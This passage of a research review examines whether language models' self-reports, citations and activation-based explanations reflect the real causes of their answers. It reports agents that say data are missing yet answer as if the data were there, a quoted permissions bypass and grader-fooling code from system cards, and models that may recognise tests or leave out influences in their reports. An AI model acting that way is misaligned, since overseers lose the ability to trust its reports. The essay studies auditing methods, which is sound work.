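When Qwen3-8B was the target, it scored much higher than Llama on both measures. But the fixed rule described earlier, which predicts a change whenever the hint names a different letter from Qwen's unhinted answer, gets almost the same overall score as Qwen. Llama correctly named Qwen's unhinted answer 71.6% of the time, so the same rule would have given it an overall score of about 66%, compared with the 58.1% it actually scored. Roughly two thirds of the 25-point gap could therefore be because Llama didn't know which letter Qwen would pick. To check this, Li and colleagues could tell both models Qwen's unhinted answer and ask only whether the hint would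 change it.

The length of the target's reply probably matters too. *Looking Inward* suggests that a model might work out a one-word answer internally before predicting it, but a model can't compose a whole film review before it writes anything. When models in that study had to predict the sentiment of a review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The behaviour in the CHIVE investigations mostly occurs in long replies to real users, and the models had to say "yes" or "no" without reasoning first. If this account is right, we would expect a tie.

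The outsider in the CHIVE test also had more information, because it read the target's reply. In the test with hints, the prompt contained no answer from the target. The advantage thus appears when the target's answer is missing from the prompt. The studies give little reason to think that a model has special knowledge of how a piece of evidence affected its answer.

### Reading the activations

If a model's activations reveal why it gave an answer, an outsider who can read them should predict the effect of an edit better than one who sees only the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with three tools:

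- **Activation oracle:** a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- **Natural-language autoencoder:** a model trained to write a description of an activation.
- **Sparse autoencoder:** a network that breaks an activation down into separate features, each with a short label.

The predictor read a transcript from Gemma 3 27B and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. It could use one tool up to five times before answering. These are the AUROCs on 1,294 cases:

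| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help when the target was Qwen3-8B either, and allowing more tool calls made no difference.

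The predictors did use what they learned. In one case, a user asked, without naming a channel, what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for another tool. From the transcript alone, Opus leaned slightly toward the correct view that changing the default would stop the behaviour. After reading the autoencoder's descriptions, which mentioned famous streamers, Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had come up with xqc as an example of a famous streamer.

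The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. A judge model found an explicit statement of the cause in only 3 of 479 cases where the edit had an effect. Weaker clues appeared in 47% of those cases and in 30% of the cases where the edit had no effect. Adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

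Earlier studies found these tools useful for detecting habits that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Such a habit often shows up in the activations as a concept that the prompt doesn't mention. When the cause is a phrase in the prompt, finding that phrase in the activations tells researchers nothing they couldn't learn by reading the prompt.

The main results exclude behaviour without a clear cause, where inside information might help most, but Karvonen and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they included those cases. They didn't allow the predictor to change the activations, because that would come close to running the removal test. The activations may contain the information in a form these tools don't extract, or it may depend on the model's weights, which determine how the model would respond to a different prompt.

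A model may be unable to report information that its activations clearly contain. In a different kind of test, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered the activations of eight open models and asked the models whether their computation had changed. Their replies were no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5007. A simple classifier that read the activations detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. A model trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly, so the untrained models' failure doesn't show that reporting is impossible.

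### What would count as introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that introspection in a strong sense requires not only privileged access but also second-order computation, meaning that the model must represent something about its own representations. A model that classifies a review as negative uses its internal states to do so, but nobody would say that it is reporting on those states. Similarly, a program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold might be right every time without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

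Singh and colleagues reran two kinds of experiment with stricter controls. In one, researchers had sorted sentences by a model's activations and shown that the model could learn the categories from examples. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well as the model. When they made the categories unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common category.

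In the other kind of experiment, researchers ask a model whether someone has inserted a concept into its activations. Singh and colleagues added a condition that used the prompt to push the model toward the concept and left its activations unchanged. Four open models often reported an insertion in this condition, despite instructions to distinguish the two. They seem to have detected something unusual without identifying its source.

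Singh and colleagues accept that the models in *Looking Inward* may have privileged access, but note that the models could be simulating their own answers. Someone who imagines eating an oyster and predicts that they would hate it uses their own tastes without observing how those tastes work. A model that says what it would have answered without a hint may be doing something similar.

In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad tests whether a model's report stays the same when its cause is fixed but the surrounding prompt changes. Konrad altered the activations of three open models and asked for counterfactual reports about emotion-like states. When the prompt included worked examples from the wrong source, the reports shifted toward that source's answers. Linking the question explicitly to the mechanism weakened this effect. Accurate reports under one prompt are therefore poor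 evidence that a model has a stable way of describing itself.

The same check would work for the professor's opinion. An experimenter could keep the question and the opinion fixed, change the worked examples of self-reports that come before the self-query, and see whether the reply changes. The removal test would give the same result each time, so if the reply changes with the examples, it must be wrong in some of the prompts.

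Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks when researchers may say that an explanation draws on a cue. The cue in the experiments was a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Adding it raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. Three of the four models tested mentioned the cue in at most 1.8% of their explanations. But an explanation can omit a cue that influenced its wording, so reading more explanations won't show whether the cue played a part.

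Eftekharizadeh separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- The activations contain information about the cue.
- Changing the activations at some point in the model changes the explanation.
- The explanation depends on which option the cue named.

Only the last claim amounts to causal access. Information about the cue is easy to find because the cue is still in the prompt, and altering almost any important activation can change what a model writes.

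A control experiment shows that the weaker evidence can be misleading. Eftekharizadeh found a pattern in one model's activations that predicted almost perfectly which option the cue had named, and editing the activations along this pattern shifted the explanation. Editing along a pattern fitted to randomly shuffled cue labels produced a shift 61% to 76% as large, so most of the effect didn't depend on the cue's content. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the edits in that comparison differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments don't establish causal access, since the explanation could depend on the cue in a way they didn't test.

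The activation patching by Guo and colleagues, the best internal evidence for accurate self-reports, doesn't fully meet this standard. Answers and reports changed together far more in the trained model than in the untrained one, which counts against the idea that any disturbance would affect both. But the paired prompts contained the same hint, so the result can't show that a report depends on which hint was present.

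### Useful reports without introspection

The strongest response to these critiques is that most users don't need introspection in the strict sense. Someone who asks whether the professor's sentence changed an answer wants a correct reply, and the removal test measures only whether the reply is correct. Singh and colleagues criticize claims that models can inspect their hidden states. They acknowledge another philosophical tradition, in which people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others, and they grant that this standard is easier to meet.

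A report can also fall short of the strict standard and still be more than a common-sense guess. After training GPT-4o to predict itself, *Looking Inward* trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed its behaviour on other prompts. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, even without new examples of self-prediction. The introspective coupling experiments found the same pattern in reports about removed hints. The process that produces these reports must be connected to the one that produces the answers, because a fixed description of the old model would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

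Whether a report comes from self-knowledge or a good guess still affects when a user can rely on it. The students in the job-applicant experiment were right about intelligence, where common sense was a good guide, and mostly wrong about the rest. A model that reports plausible causes will miss an unusual habit, such as choosing whichever television show comes first in a list. Training on removal tests can teach the model about such habits, but the CHIVE results suggest that the same training would teach another model just as much about them.

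## Citations, agents and audits

Chatbots that search the web or read a company's files usually cite sources in their answers. Readers take a citation to mean that the answer came from the cited source. Under that interpretation, a citation is a self-report about evidence, and an experimenter can check it by removing the source and running the model again.

### Support and influence

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds documents and puts them in the prompt before the model answers. Early evaluations mostly checked whether the cited document supports the statement next to it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this correctness. They call a citation faithful only if it is correct and the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model writes from memory that Berlin is the capital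 of Germany, then cites a retrieved page that agrees. A reader who checks the page will find nothing wrong, although the model would have written the same sentence without it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

They looked for it in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for this kind of work. They left the cited documents in place, took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, added it to the end of another document, and checked whether the model now cited that document for the phrase. It did so 12% of the time when the other document was random, 55% when the model had cited that document for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it.

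The 57% is better described as how often one model accepted a doctored document as a source, though *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) quotes it as the share of citations that lack faithfulness. Citing a page about large penguins isn't absurd if the words "Emperor penguin" appear at the end of it. The result also doesn't show whether the model needed the document it had originally cited.

### Removing or swapping the source

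Jain and Vedam did run the removal, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two articles. They gave the model five passages, and it answered and listed the passages it had used. They then changed one passage, preferably one that the model had listed and that annotators had marked as supporting the answer.

| Change to the passage | Qwen3-8B, correct answers | GPT-5.2, correct answers |
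|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 69% |
| Removed | 28.5% | 48% |
| Replaced with one that doesn't support the answer | 27% | 49% |
| Duplicated | 58.5% | 67% |

Without any passages, Qwen3-8B got 22% right, so removing one passage caused most of the drop in accuracy that removing all five did. One question was about the population of the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake. Qwen correctly answered 9,984, but without the passage on Brown County, Kansas, it answered "Unknown".

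The passages that models list are therefore often ones they need. But annotators had also marked most of the preferred targets, so these passages would probably have mattered whether or not the model listed them. The study did not compare them with passages that the model left off its list. Removing one passage at a time also missed some dependence. For 13.7% of the 51 questions tested with two supporting passages, removing either passage alone was harmless but removing both made the model fail, which is an instance of the overdetermination problem.

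*Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) tests small models that answer questions about videos and mark the region of the picture that supports their answer. Blacking out the marked regions turned 9.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, about twice the 4.5% for random regions of the same size. More than 90% of the correct answers stayed correct without the marked regions.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, give an example of the opposite error, in which sources the model didn't cite shifted its output. They asked a small Qwen model whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. By their measure, seven uncited documents influenced the reply and one cited document barely did. The example is weak evidence because they call a document influential if its score is at or above the median for that question, which labels about half the documents influential by design.

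In law, a decision is supposed to depend on the authority it cites. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, told seven open models to name the legal authority behind each verdict, and the models named the right one in 67% to 100% of replies. The researchers then kept the facts the same and swapped the authority. In one test, they asked six models whether a contract contained one obligation, then whether it contained another. When the correct answers differed, the models changed their verdict only 50% to 67% of the time.

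That looks like disregard for the clause, but ordinary mistakes could produce the same figures. On the full set of contracts, these models were right 58% to 77% of the time. A model that uses the clause and is right with probability p gives two different verdicts if it is right both times or wrong both times. If its errors are unrelated, this happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which comes to between 51% and 64% for these models. With twelve cases per model, the results can't distinguish a model that ignores the clause half the time from one that reads it and often misjudges it.

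In another test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the rest of the passage unchanged. The models' choice among five possible holdings changed in at most 22% of cases. They acknowledge that the name may have been redundant, because the surrounding text already described the dispute. Most lawyers would probably also choose the same holding without the name if they could still read the discussion of the case.

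Zhou and colleagues used user suggestions instead of documents and asked eleven frontier models directly what they had relied on. Nine of the models named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. GPT-5.5's rates were 55% and 23%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.66. No other model scored higher.

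Training on labels from removal tests raised the balanced accuracy of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers. Models trained on user suggestions alone got worse at reporting the influence of the other sources, so a model's accuracy about user suggestions is a poor guide to whether its citations can be trusted.

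### Agents that report missing evidence and answer anyway

An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, such as writing and running code. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested agents that analyse biological data, using 18 questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the data files without the evidence for the answer and another in which the evidence pointed to a different option. They checked every edit with a statistic chosen in advance.

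One question asked which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The researchers had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing, answered PECAM1 because it was "the only option left", and got full marks.

Agents built on three Claude models averaged 95% with the original data and 83% with no data at all. With the evidence withdrawn, they earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. In 35% of the runs without the evidence, the agent said that the question could not be answered from the data. In 84% of those runs, or about 29% of all runs without the evidence, it still gave the benchmark's answer.

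In those runs, the agent correctly reports that the evidence is gone, then answers as if it were still there. A user who sees only the final answer would assume that it came from the data. In most experiments with planted cues, the fault is instead in the self-report, which leaves out a cue that changed the answer.

The answer format explains a good part of this. The agents had to pick one of the listed options, so it was sensible to make a well-informed guess. When Zhang and Li added an option saying that the data were insufficient, credit after withdrawal fell by more than half, and accuracy on the original data didn't change.

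The format can't explain the results with the reversed data, because those data did support one of the options. The agents followed the data in 61% of those runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict with established biology, though such a conflict might be a reasonable ground for distrusting the data. Poor analysis wasn't the main problem either, because the agents could read the data well enough when they had no remembered answer to rely on. When the researchers replaced every gene name in ten questions about genes with a meaningless code, the share of runs that followed the reversed data rose from 58% to 93%, and accuracy without any data fell from 87% to 27%.

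Each agent also recorded whether the data supported its answer. Among runs that followed the reversed data, 84% claimed full support, compared with 13% of those that kept the old answer. A Claude model that graded the same runs with the original answer key was far worse at identifying the runs that followed the data (AUROC 0.12), because it gave higher scores to answers that matched a key the data no longer supported. The agents had an easier question than a self-query, though, because they could compare their answer with the data in front of them and didn't have to predict what they would have said about different data.

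If an agent like this accurately answers "no" when asked whether its answer would change without the measurements that supposedly justify it, the finding doesn't rest on the data. That would be a problem, whereas "no" is reassuring when a user asks whether a professor's opinion changed the answer.

### When the answer survives

If removing a piece of evidence doesn't change the answer, it is still risky to conclude that the model didn't use it. *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) studied programs that shorten long prompts, which operators often check by asking the same question before and after shortening. Lei and Liu deleted a sentence that annotators had marked as key to the answer and, separately, an equally long sentence that was not. In 63% to 78% of pairs, neither deletion changed the answer, so comparing answers could not distinguish the key sentence from the other one in those pairs.

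They illustrate the danger with a travel guide to the United States that contains the sentence "Drive on the right". A program removes the sentence, and a model that assumes right-hand traffic still answers correctly when asked which side to drive on. Another model then reads the shortened guide and answers "the left". Something similar happened in the experiments when key deletions that had left one model's answer unchanged were tested on a model from a different family. In 6 of 10 such pairings, these deletions changed the second model's answer more often than the control deletions did.

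The deletions also left traces inside the model whose answer didn't change. Before it writes its first word, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a log-probability. Lei and Liu compare the full list for the original prompt, ℓ_O, with the list for the shortened one, ℓ_X:

SELD(X) = 1 − correlation(ℓ_X, ℓ_O)

The score is zero if the pattern of preferences stays the same, even if the model's overall confidence changes, and it rises as the pattern changes. Among pairs with unchanged answers, the key deletion had the higher score 83% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

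The answers were not necessarily close to changing. The drop in the probability of the original answer identified the key deletion only 54% of the time, and the SELD score still worked after the researchers left out the 1,000 most likely tokens. Deleting the sentence had mostly changed the relative probabilities of answers the model would almost never give. Annotators mark sentences that support an answer, and the model may not have needed some of them to answer the question. Still, an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that a sentence had no effect, because the sentence can affect the model without changing its top choice.

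### Saying which premises could go

In *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify evidence they didn't need. In each puzzle, the model had to work out a hidden object, such as a number or a network, from observations. It received every available observation, solved the puzzle and said which observations it could do without. The researchers then removed those observations and had the model solve the puzzle again.

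| Model | Solved with all observations | Share of observations removed | Solved after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 46% | 62% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 42% | 65% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 83% | 49% |

Every model discarded observations it needed. Part of the difficulty is that observations can be dispensable one at a time but not together. Suppose the number is between 1 and 4, and the observations are that it is even, greater than 2, and equal to 4. The model can find the number from the first two observations or from the last one alone, so it can drop any one of the three if it keeps the others. But if it lists all three as unnecessary, it has none left to solve the puzzle with.

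The drop may be less serious than it looks, because Gemini threw away 83% of its observations and still solved about 70% as many puzzles as before. The study didn't remove the same share at random, so it can't show how much better than chance the models' choices were. The question was also about what the conclusion logically requires, and a model could answer that well without knowing which observations it had actually used.

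### The Kimi K2.5 email

Auditors often start with something an agent has done and try to find out why it did it. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked the open model Kimi K2.5 to improve a Myanmar-based company's email to investors. One of the company's files revealed that its main client used the product to track an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, Kimi added a warning about this to the email.

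The researchers had Kimi justify its changes in a note, and a judge model recorded which motives the notes mentioned. The researchers also edited the files to remove or counter one motive at a time.

| Motive | Mentioned in notes | Runs with a warning after the edit | Drop from 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting investors | 100% | 54% | 11 points |
| Complying with the law | 97% | 56% | 9 points |
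| Ethical concern | 84% | 35% | 30 points |

The motive that Kimi cited most was not the one with the largest measured effect. Kimi mentioned nearly everything in its notes, so they couldn't be used to tell which motive mattered most. When the researchers asked Kimi to rank its motives, it put human rights first, which matches the experiment. However, it gave the same ranking when the question was phrased in the third person, so it may have been judging the situation sensibly without consulting anything about itself.

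The experiment is also less decisive than the table suggests, because the edits differ in strength. The ethical edit replaced surveillance of people with surveillance of vehicles, which probably made the company look less risky to investors and lawyers too. The investor edit only stated that investors would not be harmed. When the researchers instead changed who would receive the email, Kimi gave a warning in 88% of runs for the company's board, 65% for new investors and 11% for landlords. By that comparison, the recipient's financial stake mattered at least as much as the ethics, and the notes were roughly right. A removal test measures the effect of an edit, but researchers still have to argue that the edit isolates the motive.

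One cause can also hide the effect of another. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the warning rate from 65% to 59%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. After the researchers had removed several other reasons for a warning, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. An auditor who tested the country only in the original set-up would have wrongly ruled it out as a cause.

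### Claims in system cards

AI developers publish system cards, which report the safety tests of a new model and sometimes explain why the model did something worrying. Karvonen and colleagues point out that many of these explanations imply an untested counterfactual. One example is the claim that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". The claim is reassuring only if it suggests that the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it thought that doing so was wrong.

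Causal claims about a model's behavior often rest on tools that read its activations. Since these tools did not help anyone predict the effects of prompt edits, the researchers advise treating causal claims based on them as suggestive evidence. They add that most case studies in system cards omit what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so nobody can tell how much the tools contributed.

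The missing experiment can be very hard to design. Suppose a model behaves well in a safety test, and an auditor suspects that it recognised the test, without saying so, and behaved well for that reason. To check this, the auditor would have to remove the recognition without changing anything else. A more realistic scenario would differ in many details, any of which could change the behaviour. In the Kimi study, the model behaved much the same whether or not it wrote that it might be in a test, but that comparison can't show the effect of suspicions it didn't write down.

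A self-report would be most valuable when an auditor cannot run the removal test, but then nobody can check the reply. Karvonen and colleagues therefore defend experiments on checkable behaviour as a proxy. If a method succeeds there, that gives some reason to trust it elsewhere, and if it fails there, it is unlikely to do better on harder questions. They acknowledge that the proxy has a weakness, because most of the behaviour they studied was simple, such as a coding mistake, whereas system cards deal with matters like code written to fool a grader. A model might also freely report the cause of a coding mistake but leave out the cause of an attempt to cheat.

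### Unable or unwilling

When a model's explanation leaves out a cause of its answer, the model may have no usable information about that cause, or it may have the information and not disclose it. If it lacks the information, better training on removal tests might fix the problem. If it is withholding the information, an auditor also has to worry that its other reports are selective. The auditor can't tell which is happening by reading the explanation because, as Eftekharizadeh notes, it looks the same whether the model used a cause without naming it or never used that cause.

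Zhou and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge in its reasoning when a suggestion had influenced it. The reasoning then distinguished suggestions that had mattered from those that hadn't with a balanced accuracy of 0.74. The closing line of the same reply, which tells the user what the model relied on, scored 0.50, no better than chance. The model had the information, since it had just written it in its reasoning. Excluding the closing line from training barely changed the scores, so the training hadn't simply taught the model to end with "none". The model failed to disclose what had influenced it, but these results don't show that it was trying to conceal anything.

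Qwen3-8B's uninformative "yes" replies about planted cues look more like inability. Rewording the question or adding a reward for accuracy could test this further. If either change made the "yes" replies match the measured effects case by case, the information must have been available all along. There would be no reason to think so if it only changed how often the model said "yes".

If a model reported harmless causes of its answers but left out embarrassing ones, that would be a sign that it was unwilling to report them. An experimenter could test this by planting one cause of each kind, chosen to change the answer equally often, and seeing which the model reports. Hao and colleagues did something similar when they inserted reasons for leaving out Einstein, and the models repeated the plausible reason far more often than the hateful one. But a model that guesses at its own reasons would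 also favor the plausible one, so the result doesn't prove that the models were hiding anything. A better experiment would use causes that are equally plausible as well as equally influential.

The amount of training a model needs also helps show whether it already had the information it reports. If a handful of correctly labelled examples made its reports accurate, it probably did, and needed only to learn what to report. If it needed thousands, and another model learned to predict its behaviour equally well from the same examples, it was more likely learning new facts about itself. A control with shuffled labels is necessary because a model may merely learn to produce the expected kind of sentence. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a model trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance.

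### When to run the experiment

A self-report can be a good lead even if it is unreliable, as long as it names a specific cause that an auditor can test. Kimi's notes were no help in ranking its motives, but the edits suggested that all three motives in the table had some effect, so the notes would have been a decent list of causes to test. A lead should also add something to what an outsider would have guessed. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an activation-reading tool had suggested the cause of some odd behaviour. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

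When a decision depends on whether a piece of evidence changed a model's answer, only an experiment is sufficient. Examples include whether a bank's model refused a loan because of the applicant's name, or whether a scientific finding rests on the data. An experiment is especially important when a model denies that something mattered, since models not trained to answer such questions often deny influence whether or not it occurred.

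To test a citation, the experimenter should rerun the model several times without the cited document and, for comparison, without an uncited document of similar length. If several documents repeat the same facts, the experimenter should remove them together. It also helps to change what the cited document says, as Zhang and Li did with their data, because a model can still guess the expected answer when the document is missing. If the model relies on the document, its answer should change to match the altered text.

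If nobody can run the experiment, the best substitute is the model's record on similar questions that somebody could check. If a model's "yes" was right 19 times out of 20 for planted cues, an auditor has some reason to take its next "yes" seriously. That record is much weaker evidence of whether the model would admit to having recognised a test.
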